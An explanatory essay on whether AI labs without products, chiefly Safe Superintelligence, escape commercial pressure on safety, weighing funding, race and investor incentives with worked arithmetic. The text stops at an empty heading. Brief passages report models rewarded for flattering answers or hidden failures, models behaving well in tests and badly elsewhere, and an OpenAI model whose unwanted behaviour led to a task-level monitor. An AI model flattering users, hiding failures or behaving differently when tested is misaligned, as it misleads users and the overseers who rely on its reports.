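# Do AI labs without products escape commercial pressure on safety?

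## What a lab without products is, and what commercial pressure means

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is an American AI company that Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded in June 2024 to safely build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms human experts in nearly every field. They planned to sell nothing until they had built it, not even a chatbot or a coding tool. In its founding statement, SSI called itself a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product". The founders wrote that, with no product cycles to distract anyone, the company's safety, security and progress would all be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

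A lab without products has no customers to rush it, so the claim is clearly right to that extent. But SSI has also taken billions of dollars from investors who hope for a large return, and several richer companies are trying to build the same thing first. Does giving up products remove the pressure that might make an AI lab careless, or only one source of it?

### SSI up to April 2025

Before SSI, Sutskever was a co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In November 2023, as a board member, he voted to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, but changed his mind within days. He left in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led a team with him on making better-than-human AI safe, resigned days later, complaining that the company had let safety "take a backseat to shiny products", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*.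 SSI's statement, published a month later, reads like an answer to that complaint, although the founders did not mention OpenAI in it.

The other two founders were Gross, who had led AI work at Apple and took charge of SSI's computing power and fundraising, and Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. By September 2024 the company had ten employees and $1 billion. Business Day (2024), carrying a Reuters report, named the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital among the investors and cited unnamed sources for a valuation of $5 billion. It also reported that SSI has an ordinary for-profit structure, whereas OpenAI had put a nonprofit parent on top of its business for the sake of safety. SSI's protection from shareholder pressure therefore depends on the shareholders' patience or the founders' influence over them. Gross said he wanted investors who would support "a couple of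 years" of research and development before SSI brought its product to market, so the company planned from the start to sell a product and had a rough date for doing so.

SSI's valuation rose more than sixfold in about seven months, while the company still had no revenue and no public product. In early February 2025, Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* reported that the firm had earned no revenue and that outsiders knew very little about its work. Less than two weeks later, Fortune (2025), citing Bloomberg, put the figure under discussion at more than $30 billion. The round that followed raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, including $500 million from the investment firm Greenoaks, as CTech's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence raises $2B at $32B valuation* reported. Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the chipmaker Nvidia also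 invested.

Israel Hayom (2025), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company also still had only about 20 employees that March and discouraged them from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles. Its website held little more than a 223-word mission statement. This secrecy makes the founders' claim hard to test, because most of the available evidence about how pressure affects safety work comes from companies that sell products.

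### Other labs with nothing to sell

SSI is the best-known of what the press calls neolabs, recent AI start-ups that put research first, whether or not they sell anything yet. Their founders are usually well-known researchers who have left a large AI company or a university. An October 2026 Business Standard article by Singh, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 neolabs that researchers had founded over two years and that had raised $23 billion in total. Under 35 per cent of them, or at most ten, had released a commercial offering. Slightly more than half had published any code, and that code was often a research demonstration. The Economist put SSI's funding at $8 billion, after a later investment from Nvidia.

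Other counts differ widely. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* gives more than 40 labs and $40 billion. Leonis Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm, counts 119 labs and $94.3 billion since 2024, according to Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), but its list includes robotics and AI for science as well as general-purpose models. Etzioni's GeekWire column, *The Virgin Unicorns*, lists only twelve companies, which have raised about $30 billion, over half of it by Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded. That total is more than The Economist's 29, so the two lists can't cover the same firms. Some caution about the larger numbers seems sensible, since Radical Ventures invests in neolabs and ends its article by inviting founders to get in touch. Still, on both The Economist's and Leonis Capital's figures, most neolabs earn nothing from customers.

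They earn nothing for different reasons, though. SSI refuses on principle to sell anything yet. GZERO Media's *What is safe superintelligence* quotes Sutskever telling Bloomberg in 2024 that safe superintelligence would be the first product and that the company "will not do anything else up until then". Flapping Airplanes, a lab looking for ways to train AI models on less data and with fewer chips, raised $1 billion in 2026 with no product on the market. But Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports that it intends to sell its technology once it exists. Its lack of customers is a stage that most research-heavy companies go through.

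Thinking Machines Lab used to be a lab without products. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it, and it raised $2 billion before releasing anything. In October 2025 it released Tinker, a tool that researchers and developers use to adapt existing AI models to particular tasks, but the press still calls it a neolab.

"Product-free lab", the narrower term, means an AI company that trains its own models and has chosen to sell nothing, either for now or until it reaches a stated research goal. SSI and Flapping Airplanes both fit this definition, and Thinking Machines no longer does. The reason for having no products matters because staff and investors have grounds to plan on there being none only if the lab has ruled them out. A lab that expects to launch something in eighteen months may already be working towards the launch. Even a lab that has ruled out products can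 change its mind, and by January 2026 some observers thought Sutskever was hinting that SSI might release something early.

### Product, funding and race pressure

Commercial pressure takes several forms, and giving up products affects some of them much more than others.

Product pressure comes from customers, release dates and competing products. Suppose a company has promised shops a new kettle for December, and in late November an engineer asks for two more weeks to test the switch. The shops have cleared their shelves and a rival's kettle is already on sale, so the delay would cost the company a lot of money. That puts pressure on her to skip the test, even if nobody orders her to.

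AI products also use computing capacity that could go to research. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, note that established labs often complain of having too little data-centre capacity to do exploratory research, train new models and serve existing customers at once. A lab with no customers can give most of its capacity to research. This is probably its most concrete advantage, but it must first obtain that capacity, and Kahn and Goldman add that younger labs may struggle to get enough chips.

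Funding pressure comes from investors who expect a return and from the need to raise money again. In staged financing, investors pay in instalments so that they can stop if progress disappoints. A couple building their own house on a bank loan face similar pressure if the bank pays out one part after the foundations are in, another after the walls are up, and the rest after the roof is on. They have no customers, but they still want the roof on before the bank's inspector comes, and they will be reluctant to dig up a drain that might be fine.

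Race pressure is the pressure to reach some capability before rivals do, whether or not anyone sells anything. Two drivers who spot the last free parking space will each speed up because the other might take it, even though neither has customers or investors.

In practice, these pressures mix. When an AI company brings a launch forward because a competitor is about to release a stronger model, it may fear losing customers, losing the lead, or looking weak just before it raises money from investors. A rough test is to ask whether the company would still have a reason to hurry if it had no customers.

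SSI's written claim covers "short-term commercial pressures", which certainly include product pressure. Sutskever went further when he told Bloomberg, in the fuller quotation that GZERO Media gives, that SSI would also escape "having to be stuck in a competitive rat race". That sounds like race pressure. Yet he and his colleagues also said in their founding statement that they planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible", so long as safety stayed ahead. SSI may want speed for reasons other than competition, but a lab that is in no race would not obviously need to go as fast as it can.

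The founders wrote nothing about funding except that their team, investors and business model were "all aligned" with the goal. Hetzner (2024) remarked at the time, in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, that it was unclear how the founders would pay their bills and earn their investors a return.

A company like this funds itself by selling new shares to venture capital funds. It spends the money on salaries and above all on compute, the computing power needed to train, test and run AI models. Radical Ventures estimates that compute takes well over half of a typical neolab's spending, and that venture money alone rarely covers it. Labs therefore also make deals with chipmakers and cloud companies, which may both buy shares in a lab and sell it computing power. Alphabet has done both with SSI, according to Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder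 Sutskever's SSI, source says*. A company's runway is the time it has before its money runs out. A lab that has $3 billion and spends $1 billion a year has a runway of three years, and if it still has no revenue, it must find new investors before then.

The lab owes its investors no repayments, and without revenue it has no profits to pay them as dividends. They mostly get their money back by selling their shares on the stock market, in a takeover or in a later funding round, and they do well only if the price has risen a lot by then. Etzioni writes that early-stage investors aim for ten times what they put in. For Greenoaks, whose $500 million bought roughly 1.6 per cent of SSI, that would mean a stake worth $5 billion. SSI would then have to be worth about $320 billion, and more if it issued further shares in the meantime. Etzioni expects most of his twelve labs to return nothing, in which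 case one winner would have to make up for the rest, and he estimates that it would need to be worth something like $1.3 trillion. Investors can wait years for such an outcome, but they seem much less likely to be content with a lab that never sells anything.

### What "safety" covers

Sutskever told Bloomberg that by "safe" he meant "safe like nuclear safety", not the moderation of offensive content, which internet companies call "trust and safety". In the debate over product-free labs, safety covers four things. The first is testing a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before anyone, including the lab's own staff, uses it. The second is security, which means stopping thieves from stealing the model and stopping the model from reaching systems it should not touch. The third is alignment research, which tries to make a model act as its makers intend even in unfamiliar situations.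 The fourth is willingness to delay when the tests look bad or when nobody yet knows how to interpret them.

A lab can do well on one of these and badly on another. SSI made job candidates leave their phones in a Faraday cage, a box that blocks radio signals, before they entered the office. That suggests it takes secrecy seriously, but doesn't show how it tests its models.

Pressure also affects the four in different ways. Testing, security and alignment research need people and computing power, so a company short of either can neglect them without ever deciding to. Delay takes time, and a company has less of it when it faces a launch date, is running out of money or has a fast rival. Deciding when to stop testing is always a matter of judgement because, as Singh notes, tests can reveal failures but can't prove that every serious problem is gone. Someone with a budget and a schedule therefore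 always has to turn down a reasonable argument for another month of tests.

People mostly take one of three positions on SSI's claim. Those who accept it hold that a lab with no launch dates or users can give safety the time and computing power it needs. Some critics answer that investors and rivals will put pressure on the lab in place of customers, so it will hurry anyway. Others think selling products makes AI development more careful, because ordinary users run into faults while the models are still fairly weak and outsiders get a chance to see what the company is building.

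## The case that having no products protects safety work

The founders of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) made this argument in one sentence of their founding statement and did not explain how having no product cycles would make anything safer. Sutskever said more in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that companies in the market "have to participate in the rat race" and so face difficult trade-offs. He liked the idea of concentrating on research and coming out "only when we are ready, and not before". But he also gave reasons why SSI might change its plan, so he was not committing the company to staying out of the market.

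The statement and the interview suggest several ways that having no products could protect safety work, some much more convincing than others.

### No launch date

A company that sells AI can lose money whenever it delays a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If an extra month of tests sent 1 per cent of that business to a rival for the month, the delay would cost Anthropic about $38 million, and more if the customers stayed away. A lab with no customers would pay only salaries and computing bills during that month, which it would have paid anyway.

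This seems to be the most solid part of SSI's case, because it follows directly from having nothing to launch. There is also some evidence that the market affects product companies' schedules. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, thinks OpenAI probably passed up a slower way of training GPT-5, its flagship model of 2025, because of strong market pressures. That is an outsider's inference about training, and it doesn't establish whether deadlines have also cut safety tests short.

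But the protection lasts only until the lab has something to release. SSI plans to release something eventually, and Sutskever told Patel that even a lab going straight for superintelligence would release it gradually. From then on, it would have customers waiting for the next version, as other labs do.

### Training models to look good

Companies want a new model to score well on the public tests that people compare on release day. Sutskever thinks this leads researchers to choose training exercises that resemble the tests, often without meaning to. He compared the resulting model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. The student wins contests, but will probably have a worse career than a classmate who practised for 100 hours and also did well.

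Sutskever offered this as a possible explanation for why models pass hard tests and then make silly mistakes, such as fixing one bug in a program by bringing back an earlier one. He did not apply it to safety tests, but the same reasoning extends to them. If a lab has trained a model to do well on a test, a good score is weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

A company that trains its models on customers' ratings risks rewarding answers that flatter people or hide a failure, since customers may rate those answers highly. A lab with no users avoids this risk, but it may pay people to rate answers, and they like flattery too. It also needs a way to show itself and its investors that it is making progress. Test scores are the obvious measure, so it still has a motive to train its models to the test.

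### Keeping quiet

Patel suggested that once a lab released a product built on the right approach, everyone else would see how to copy it. Sutskever doubted that they would see how it worked, but he thought they would see "that something different is possible, and that is information", and would then try to work out how it was done.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the same effect from the followers' side. A company behind the leaders can skip expensive experiments by reading what the leaders publish, studying how their models behave, or training its own model on those models' answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. MiniMax could not have done this if Anthropic had kept Claude internal.

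So a lab that releases nothing should speed up its rivals less than one that does, though it is hard to say how much less. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers who save on experiments should spend a larger share of their research budget on training the finished model. Among Chinese companies, MiniMax fitted this pattern but Z.ai did not, so Denain and Wu called the evidence inconclusive.

A lab can also provoke its rivals without a product. When Nvidia invested in SSI in July 2026, Sutskever announced that "we have research that is worthy of scaling up". Nvidia said it decided to invest after seeing the company's "closely guarded" work, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*. Competitors learned that a chipmaker that had seen SSI's method was willing to invest $5 billion, by Bloomberg's account, though they learned nothing about the method itself.

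### Freedom to drop an idea

For several years AI companies have improved their models mainly by scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Sutskever told Patel that companies love this because it is a "very low-risk way of investing your resources". Telling researchers to come up with something new is riskier. He said SSI has a few ideas that look promising and wants to find out whether they are.

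Having no products could make it easier for a lab to abandon an unsafe model. A lab might discover that its training method produces models that behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. If millions of subscribers use those models, the company must either keep them running while it looks for a replacement or switch them off and lose the income. A lab without subscribers can delete them and start again within days.

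But Sutskever was talking about research risk, and his argument applies to safety only if the lab is willing to abandon its work. That may be harder at SSI than at a company with a dozen projects. SSI has no sales to lose, but nearly all of its $32 billion valuation in 2025 must have rested on a few unpublished ideas and the people who had them.

### Computing power

Sutskever's most specific argument concerns compute. SSI had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview, much less than its largest rivals. But he said those rivals spend a lot of their money on inference (running finished models for customers). They also need engineers and salespeople, and some of their researchers work on product features. After subtracting all this, he claimed, "the difference becomes a lot smaller".

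Patel objected that OpenAI was spending an estimated $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, not counting inference. That is roughly twice what SSI had raised since its founding.

The available estimates mostly support Patel. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024. Inference took $1.8 billion, training $3 billion and research an estimated $2 billion, so research and development, including training, made up about 74 per cent. The research figure is the least certain, because press reports gave only $1 billion of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years, and Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two. If OpenAI spent only $1 billion on research, the share would still be 69 per cent. The documents behind the press reports also included a forecast for the last quarter and presumably left out Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its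 own products.

Only a small part of that money went into training the models that OpenAI sold. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of its released models cost about $500 million, or roughly a tenth of its research and development compute spending. The rest paid for things such as experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released.

Comparing OpenAI in 2024 with a hypothetical lab that has SSI's $3 billion shows how this affects Sutskever's argument. The lab spends the money evenly over three years and puts 70 per cent of it into compute, or $0.7 billion a year. It serves no customers, so all of that compute spending goes to research.

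| What the comparison includes | OpenAI, 2024 | Lab with no products | OpenAI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | $6.8 billion | $0.7 billion | 9.7 times |
| Without inference | $5.0 billion | $0.7 billion | 7.1 times |
| Without inference or final training runs | $4.5 billion | $0.7 billion | 6.4 times |

Sutskever is right that the gap shrinks, but on these assumptions it shrinks by only about a third.

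He gave a better answer when Patel pressed him. OpenAI's spending "becomes fragmented", he said, because it has more lines of research and more kinds of data to handle. In the example, if OpenAI split its $4.5 billion evenly among seven projects, each would get about $640 million, slightly less than the small lab could put into a single idea. The same could well be true of the real companies. But outsiders don't know how OpenAI divides its research budget, and Epoch AI's figures don't separate basic research from work on the next product. OpenAI could also move money to whichever project starts to look important.

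Sutskever also argued that it takes little compute to show that a good idea works. AlexNet, the image-recognition system he helped build in 2012, ran on two graphics chips. The researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used at most 64 for any one experiment. Patel pointed out that the transformer caught on because it kept working at larger scales. Sutskever agreed, and accepted that building the best system takes far more compute than testing an idea.

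SSI has since sought that larger scale. It says Nvidia's investment will let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Its rivals are growing quickly too. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*), which is more than SSI has raised in total, by The Economist's figure.

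Serving customers may not take much away from research in any case. Tom's Hardware calculates that it took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44 per cent a year earlier. At least 66 per cent went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, who paid it $16.3 billion, so its products now bring in far more than they cost to run, before marketing and partners' fees. At OpenAI, however, the cost of serving customers has risen steeply. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4 billion on inference between August and December 2025, more than double what it spent in all of 2024.

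A lab can be short of compute as well as money. Anthropic also reported that its customers wanted more compute than it had and that all its work draws on one shared pool, so its researchers compete with paying customers for chips, however profitable those customers are. This is probably the best version of the compute argument, and it holds even if SSI's budget is much smaller than its rivals'.

### What the founders left open

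The founders claimed protection only from "short-term" commercial pressures. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever replied that the company was focusing on research for now and that the answer "will reveal itself". He also guessed that AI able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, which is longer than the imaginary lab's money would last. Nvidia's investment gives SSI more time, but a tenfold increase in compute will presumably also use up money faster. If his forecast is right, SSI will probably need more money from investors, or some income from customers, before its research succeeds.

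SSI's founders promised to go as fast as possible only while safety stays ahead. That promise is stricter than it first appears, because it obliges SSI to slow down whenever its safety work falls behind. But the founders didn't explain how they would measure whether safety was ahead, or who would decide that it wasn't. They also said their business model insulates "progress" as well as safety and security from commercial pressure. A lab with no customers can use the staff and compute it saves to test its models more thoroughly, or to make them more powerful sooner.

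At SSI it may be hard to tell which of these is happening. Sutskever told Patel that the company is investigating how models generalise, meaning how well they apply what they have learned to unfamiliar situations. He thinks poor generalisation explains why models learn so much less efficiently than people, and he suggested that it may also make it hard to teach them human values. If he is right, a breakthrough would help with both problems. It would then be equally fair for SSI to call nearly all of its research safety work and for a critic to call it a race to build a more capable model.

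## The case that investors and rivals take the place of customers

Most sceptics of SSI's plan accept that a lab without customers has no launch dates to meet. But the lab still has to pay for chips and salaries, and the sceptics doubt that investors will be more patient than customers would have been.

### Doubts at the launch

"No product means no revenue", the AI publication Transformer wrote in *Ilya Sutskever is betting on very cheap superintelligence* on the day the founders announced SSI. Investors would therefore have to cover the whole cost. A common guess at the time was that a computing cluster able to train human-level AI would cost $100 billion or more. Transformer thought nobody could raise that much without a product plan, and inferred that Sutskever expected to manage with around $10 billion by finding much better algorithms. SSI has now reportedly raised $8 billion, which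 is close to that figure. Transformer thought it less likely that a giant such as Apple or Nvidia would pay, because Sutskever's worries about safety would make him reluctant to cede control to a powerful institution. Nvidia has since invested, though that does not necessarily give it a say over SSI's research.

Abram Brown, an editor at The Information, worried about whose money SSI would raise. Venture capital funds invest on behalf of others, including public pension funds, who expect the companies they back to have some strategy for making a profit. Brown hoped that anyone who put money into SSI would think of their investment as a philanthropic donation. He didn't doubt that SSI would find the money, and Gross had told Bloomberg that raising capital would not be one of the company's problems.

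The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine pointed out that OpenAI also began as a lab free of outside commercial pressures, and that now "every once in a while it shoots out a new AI firm" that wants to be free of the commercial pressures at OpenAI. Simon Willison reposted the passage on his blog. In the thread *ilya sutskever created a new agi startup* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked how SSI, with a smaller team, less money and a late start, could expect to reach superintelligence sooner and more safely than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

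In a later Substack essay, *Does Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence company make any sense?*, Friedman calls SSI's finances "pure belief financing" because investors and staff are betting that the company will one day own a superintelligence. If progress is slow, he expects the belief to fade. SSI would then have to start selling something, accept a far lower valuation or let a larger company buy it. He thinks investors will praise safety in public while nearly all of their payoff depends on whether SSI can "build the thing first". But he concedes that a lab with no product pressure will find it easier to walk away from an obviously dangerous release.

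Those two judgements conflict. Which matters more depends on how much say investors have and what they would lose if the lab decided to wait.

### Dependence on investors

A lab that has no product revenue and is running out of money may have to accept terms from investors that a lab with steady revenue could refuse.

Suppose two labs each spend $2 billion a year, and one earns $1.5 billion a year from customers while the other earns nothing. If investors demand that the first lab hurry, it can refuse their money and survive by cutting its spending by a quarter. If every investor refuses to put more money into the second lab, it must close when its cash runs out, so it has a reason to care what investors think long before any of them makes a demand.

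This argument is good for investors as a group but weaker for any particular investor. A lab that many funds want to back can turn down the impatient ones, and SSI seems to have been in that position in 2025. According to the Financial Times, as cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises 2 billion for AI startup with no product*, even SSI's investors had received only limited insight into its research. Investors who can't see the research are badly placed to tell a lab which tests to skip, or to notice if it skips them.

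Revenue doesn't make a lab independent either. OpenAI had the best-known AI product in the world in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and took him back within days. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, attributes his return to pressure from "superstakeholders", groups other than traditional shareholders that hold a large stake in a company's future profits. At OpenAI these were the staff, who held equity, and Microsoft, which supplied money and computing power. SSI has similar backers in Alphabet and Nvidia. Anthropic has revenue, but it now also answers to stock market investors after the share sale described in Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*. Having customers makes a lab less dependent on investors, but every leading lab still needs investors.

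### The all-or-nothing payoff

Now suppose a lab has built its superintelligence and must decide whether to release it. Release will bring in 1,000, in arbitrary units, if it goes well and 0 if it fails.

One company already has a business worth 300, which it keeps only if it withholds the new system. If the release succeeds, superintelligence replaces its old products, and if it fails, the accident ruins the company. On average, release is worth 1,000 times the chance of success. That is less than 300 when the chance is below 30 per cent, so in that case the company does better to withhold.

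A lab with nothing else to sell gets 0 if it withholds its system, so it gains from release at any chance of success above zero. If success is 10 per cent likely, release is worth 100 on average. The company with the business worth 300 would withhold its system at those odds, while the lab would release despite a 90 per cent chance of failure.

The example assumes that only money counts and that the company doesn't bear the losses it causes to others. The second assumption is partly realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to prevent them. An earlier edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), notes that a company can also lose its users' trust and its reputation after a risky release, which is how the company in the example loses its 300.

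The company's threshold is the value of its existing business divided by the value of success, so it falls as success becomes more valuable. If success were worth 10,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold would fall from 30 per cent to 3. Friedman justifies SSI's valuation by supposing that the winner might capture 1 to 5 per cent of the world's economic surplus for decades. If success is worth anything like that much, a chatbot business will do little to restrain its owner, and the example is nearly as worrying for OpenAI as for SSI.

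### Waiting a year

A real lab can also delay release to do more tests. Suppose release has a 60 per cent chance of success today and a 90 per cent chance after another year of safety work. Releasing now is worth 600, while waiting is worth 900 if the lab still has money in a year and no rival has taken the prize.

The lab with nothing else should wait if it is more than two-thirds likely to get that second chance. The company with a business worth 300 should wait if it is more than 50 per cent likely to get one, because it would still have the business if it didn't (assuming the business could survive a rival's superintelligence). The gap between the two is much smaller than in the original example. A lab with patient investors and no close rival has a purely financial reason to finish its tests, even if it has no other product.

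Rivals can remove that reason. SSI has no market share to lose, but a faster rival could take everything it is working for. That makes the second chance less likely, and so does an investor who threatens to stop funding it. The arithmetic can't show how closely labs actually race or how often investors make such threats, so those questions need evidence.

### What the replies change

Defenders of labs like SSI can dispute the example's assumptions. The table shows, under different assumptions, the chance of success above which each firm would gain from an immediate release.

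| Assumption | Company with a business worth 300 | Lab with nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30% | 0% |
| Investors lose 200 elsewhere if the release fails | 42% | 17% |
| Whoever decides counts 1,000 of harm to other people | 65% | 50% |
| Whoever decides counts 9,000 of harm to other people | 93% | 90% |
| The lab could sell its research for 50 | 30% | 5% |

### Founders who care about more than money

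The most important objection is to the assumption that only money counts. If SSI's founders control the company and would hate to cause a disaster, they will demand good odds however much their investors stand to earn. When 9,000 of harm is included in the calculation, the lab without products needs a 90 per cent chance of success and the company with products needs 93 per cent. The odds they demand then depend almost entirely on the character of the people in charge rather than on whether they have products.

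*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* lists several ways for founders to keep control, suggested by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, including shares with extra votes and a company charter that rules out harmful business. Limiting investors' returns would also help. If success paid 100 instead of 1,000, a decision-maker who counted failure as a harm of 1,000 would need a 91 per cent chance of success to go ahead, rather than 50 per cent. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns at up to a hundred times their investment but has reportedly removed the caps, according to Weiss (2026), a law review article on how AI companies divide control and profits. When SSI launched, Hetzner noted that its founders had not revealed whether they would cap investors' returns.

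Legal control can fail, however. The directors who dismissed Altman had full legal authority over OpenAI and apparently acted partly out of concern for safety, but they gave way after 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that the directors may have made OpenAI less safe, since several of its most safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. They compare the episode with one at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors tried to end sales in Israel against the wishes of its owner, Unilever. Unilever then gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling there permanently.

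Anthropic's founders gave a trust the power to appoint directors who would protect the company's mission, but they let a large enough majority of shareholders abolish the trust. Fried and Reiter expect other companies to copy this arrangement. If they are right, investors will usually have final control, even at labs whose founders set out to prevent it.

Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman suggests that he puts some things above money, but he quickly changed his mind, which suggests that he can yield to pressure. One LessWrong commenter thought the affair showed he lacked the courage for the job. Another wanted a panel of independent experts to review SSI's safety plan, and said no individual should be the final judge of a system he is building himself. That worry seems fair even if the founder is brave and honest, because he may misjudge his chance of success. If he requires a 90 per cent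 chance and believes he has 95, he will release the system even though his estimate may be wrong.

### Investors who would suffer too

A catastrophe would also hurt the lab's owners, so they would bear some of the losses it caused outside the lab. Alphabet could lose its search business, and pension funds own shares in much of the economy. If a failed release would cost the lab's investors 200 elsewhere, they should want at least a 17 per cent chance of success before the lab goes ahead, which is better than zero but still too low to be reassuring.

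Hart and Zingales explain why such investors may still not object. In their theory, shareholders act on their consciences only as far as they feel responsible for the outcome, and someone with a tiny stake knows his vote won't decide anything. This problem is worst in publicly traded companies. A private lab with a few large backers may do better because each has some influence, and on this point SSI looks safer than Anthropic.

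Courts can also make a firm pay for harm to others. California has sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed AI models without the necessary safeguards. The state cited an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. But a court can collect little from a lab that has spent its investors' money and earned none of its own.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists the market, liability law and regulation as the three usual sources of pressure on companies to make safe products. A lab with no customers lacks market pressure, which may be a real loss. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI company that sells access to its model to several competing businesses. In this setup, the company can profit from making the model safer even if accidents don't damage its own reputation. Askell, Brundage and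 Hadfield are less hopeful about the market, because buyers often can't tell how risky an AI system is and so won't pay extra for a safer one.

### Other things to sell

The last reply is that investors could still get money back if a lab withheld its product. A lab that decided its superintelligence was too dangerous to release could still license a training method, sell itself or return its unspent cash.

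SSI's staff are valuable in themselves. Levine (2025), in *The Perfect AI Startup*, guesses that an AI researcher has a market value of at least $10 million, and a good one much more. At $10 million each, the 20 or so people who worked at SSI in March 2025 would have been worth $200 million, less than 1 per cent of the $32 billion valuation that investors accepted around the same time. Even at $100 million each, they would have been worth only about 6 per cent of it. Investors would get something back, but only a small part of what they had hoped for.

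SSI could give itself more to fall back on by selling a less powerful system first. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that the company could be about to present its AI. If SSI sold access to a model and the business grew, it would have more to lose from a reckless release, but it would also come under product pressure. It could avoid that pressure by selling its research to a larger lab, but the buyer would then decide what to release, and would probably have customers, investors and rivals of its own.

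## The case that selling products makes AI development more careful

If SSI started selling a model, some people in the field would see that as good for safety. They think a company learns how its AI goes wrong mainly by letting people use it, and that customers, courts and regulators then give it reasons to fix the faults. OpenAI is the best-known defender of the claim about learning from use. In 2019, three researchers then at OpenAI set out the claim about incentives, along with the conditions under which it fails.

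### Releasing models in steps

OpenAI releases successively stronger models so that developers and the public learn from their use, a policy it calls iterative deployment. The fullest defence of this policy is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025. The company used to expect a sudden jump from AI that solves toy problems to AI that changes the world. Developers could prepare for such a jump only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. If so, it argues, the way to make the next system safe is to study how people use and misuse the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

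The public also needs time to adjust as AI grows more capable, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety*. A school that has seen a chatbot write mediocre essays can change its homework before a better chatbot arrives. If a lab releases nothing until it has superintelligence, schools and governments get no practice with its system, though they will have had some with its rivals' products.

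Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in the 2025 statement. He also thought it leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). He has a point about the history, since OpenAI did eventually publish GPT-2 in stages. His second complaint matters more because tests are often inconclusive, so the decision to release a model often depends on whether the company requires proof of danger or proof of safety.

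OpenAI's rules have since become stricter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November after a series of incidents, describes a safety review before staff can use a research model and another before its outside release. The company also asks for stronger evidence of good behaviour during training, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's standards. This puts more of the burden of proof on whoever wants to release a model. Altman still defended iterative deployment at a conference the same day. 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), relaying the New York Times, reported him as saying that facing reality is the only way OpenAI knows to make the technology safe.

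### What a crowd can find

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. If the 20 employees of a small lab each have 50 conversations a day with it, they will see the fault roughly once every 100 days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one conversation a week, the same fault would appear 5,000 times a week. The users would also bring problems that no tester had thought of.

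However, most of those 5,000 people would not recognise or report the fault, and all of them would have received dangerous advice. Public use finds faults quickly partly because it exposes so many people to them.

A lab can get some of the benefit without selling anything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI gave some of its staff access and found unwanted behaviour that its tests had not caught. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging one action at a time, before restoring access. OpenAI counts this as a success for iterative deployment, but the users were its own employees. SSI could do the same on a smaller scale, but it would find it harder to reproduce the variety of things people try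 when they have paid for a tool and need it for their own work.

### Customers who pay for safety

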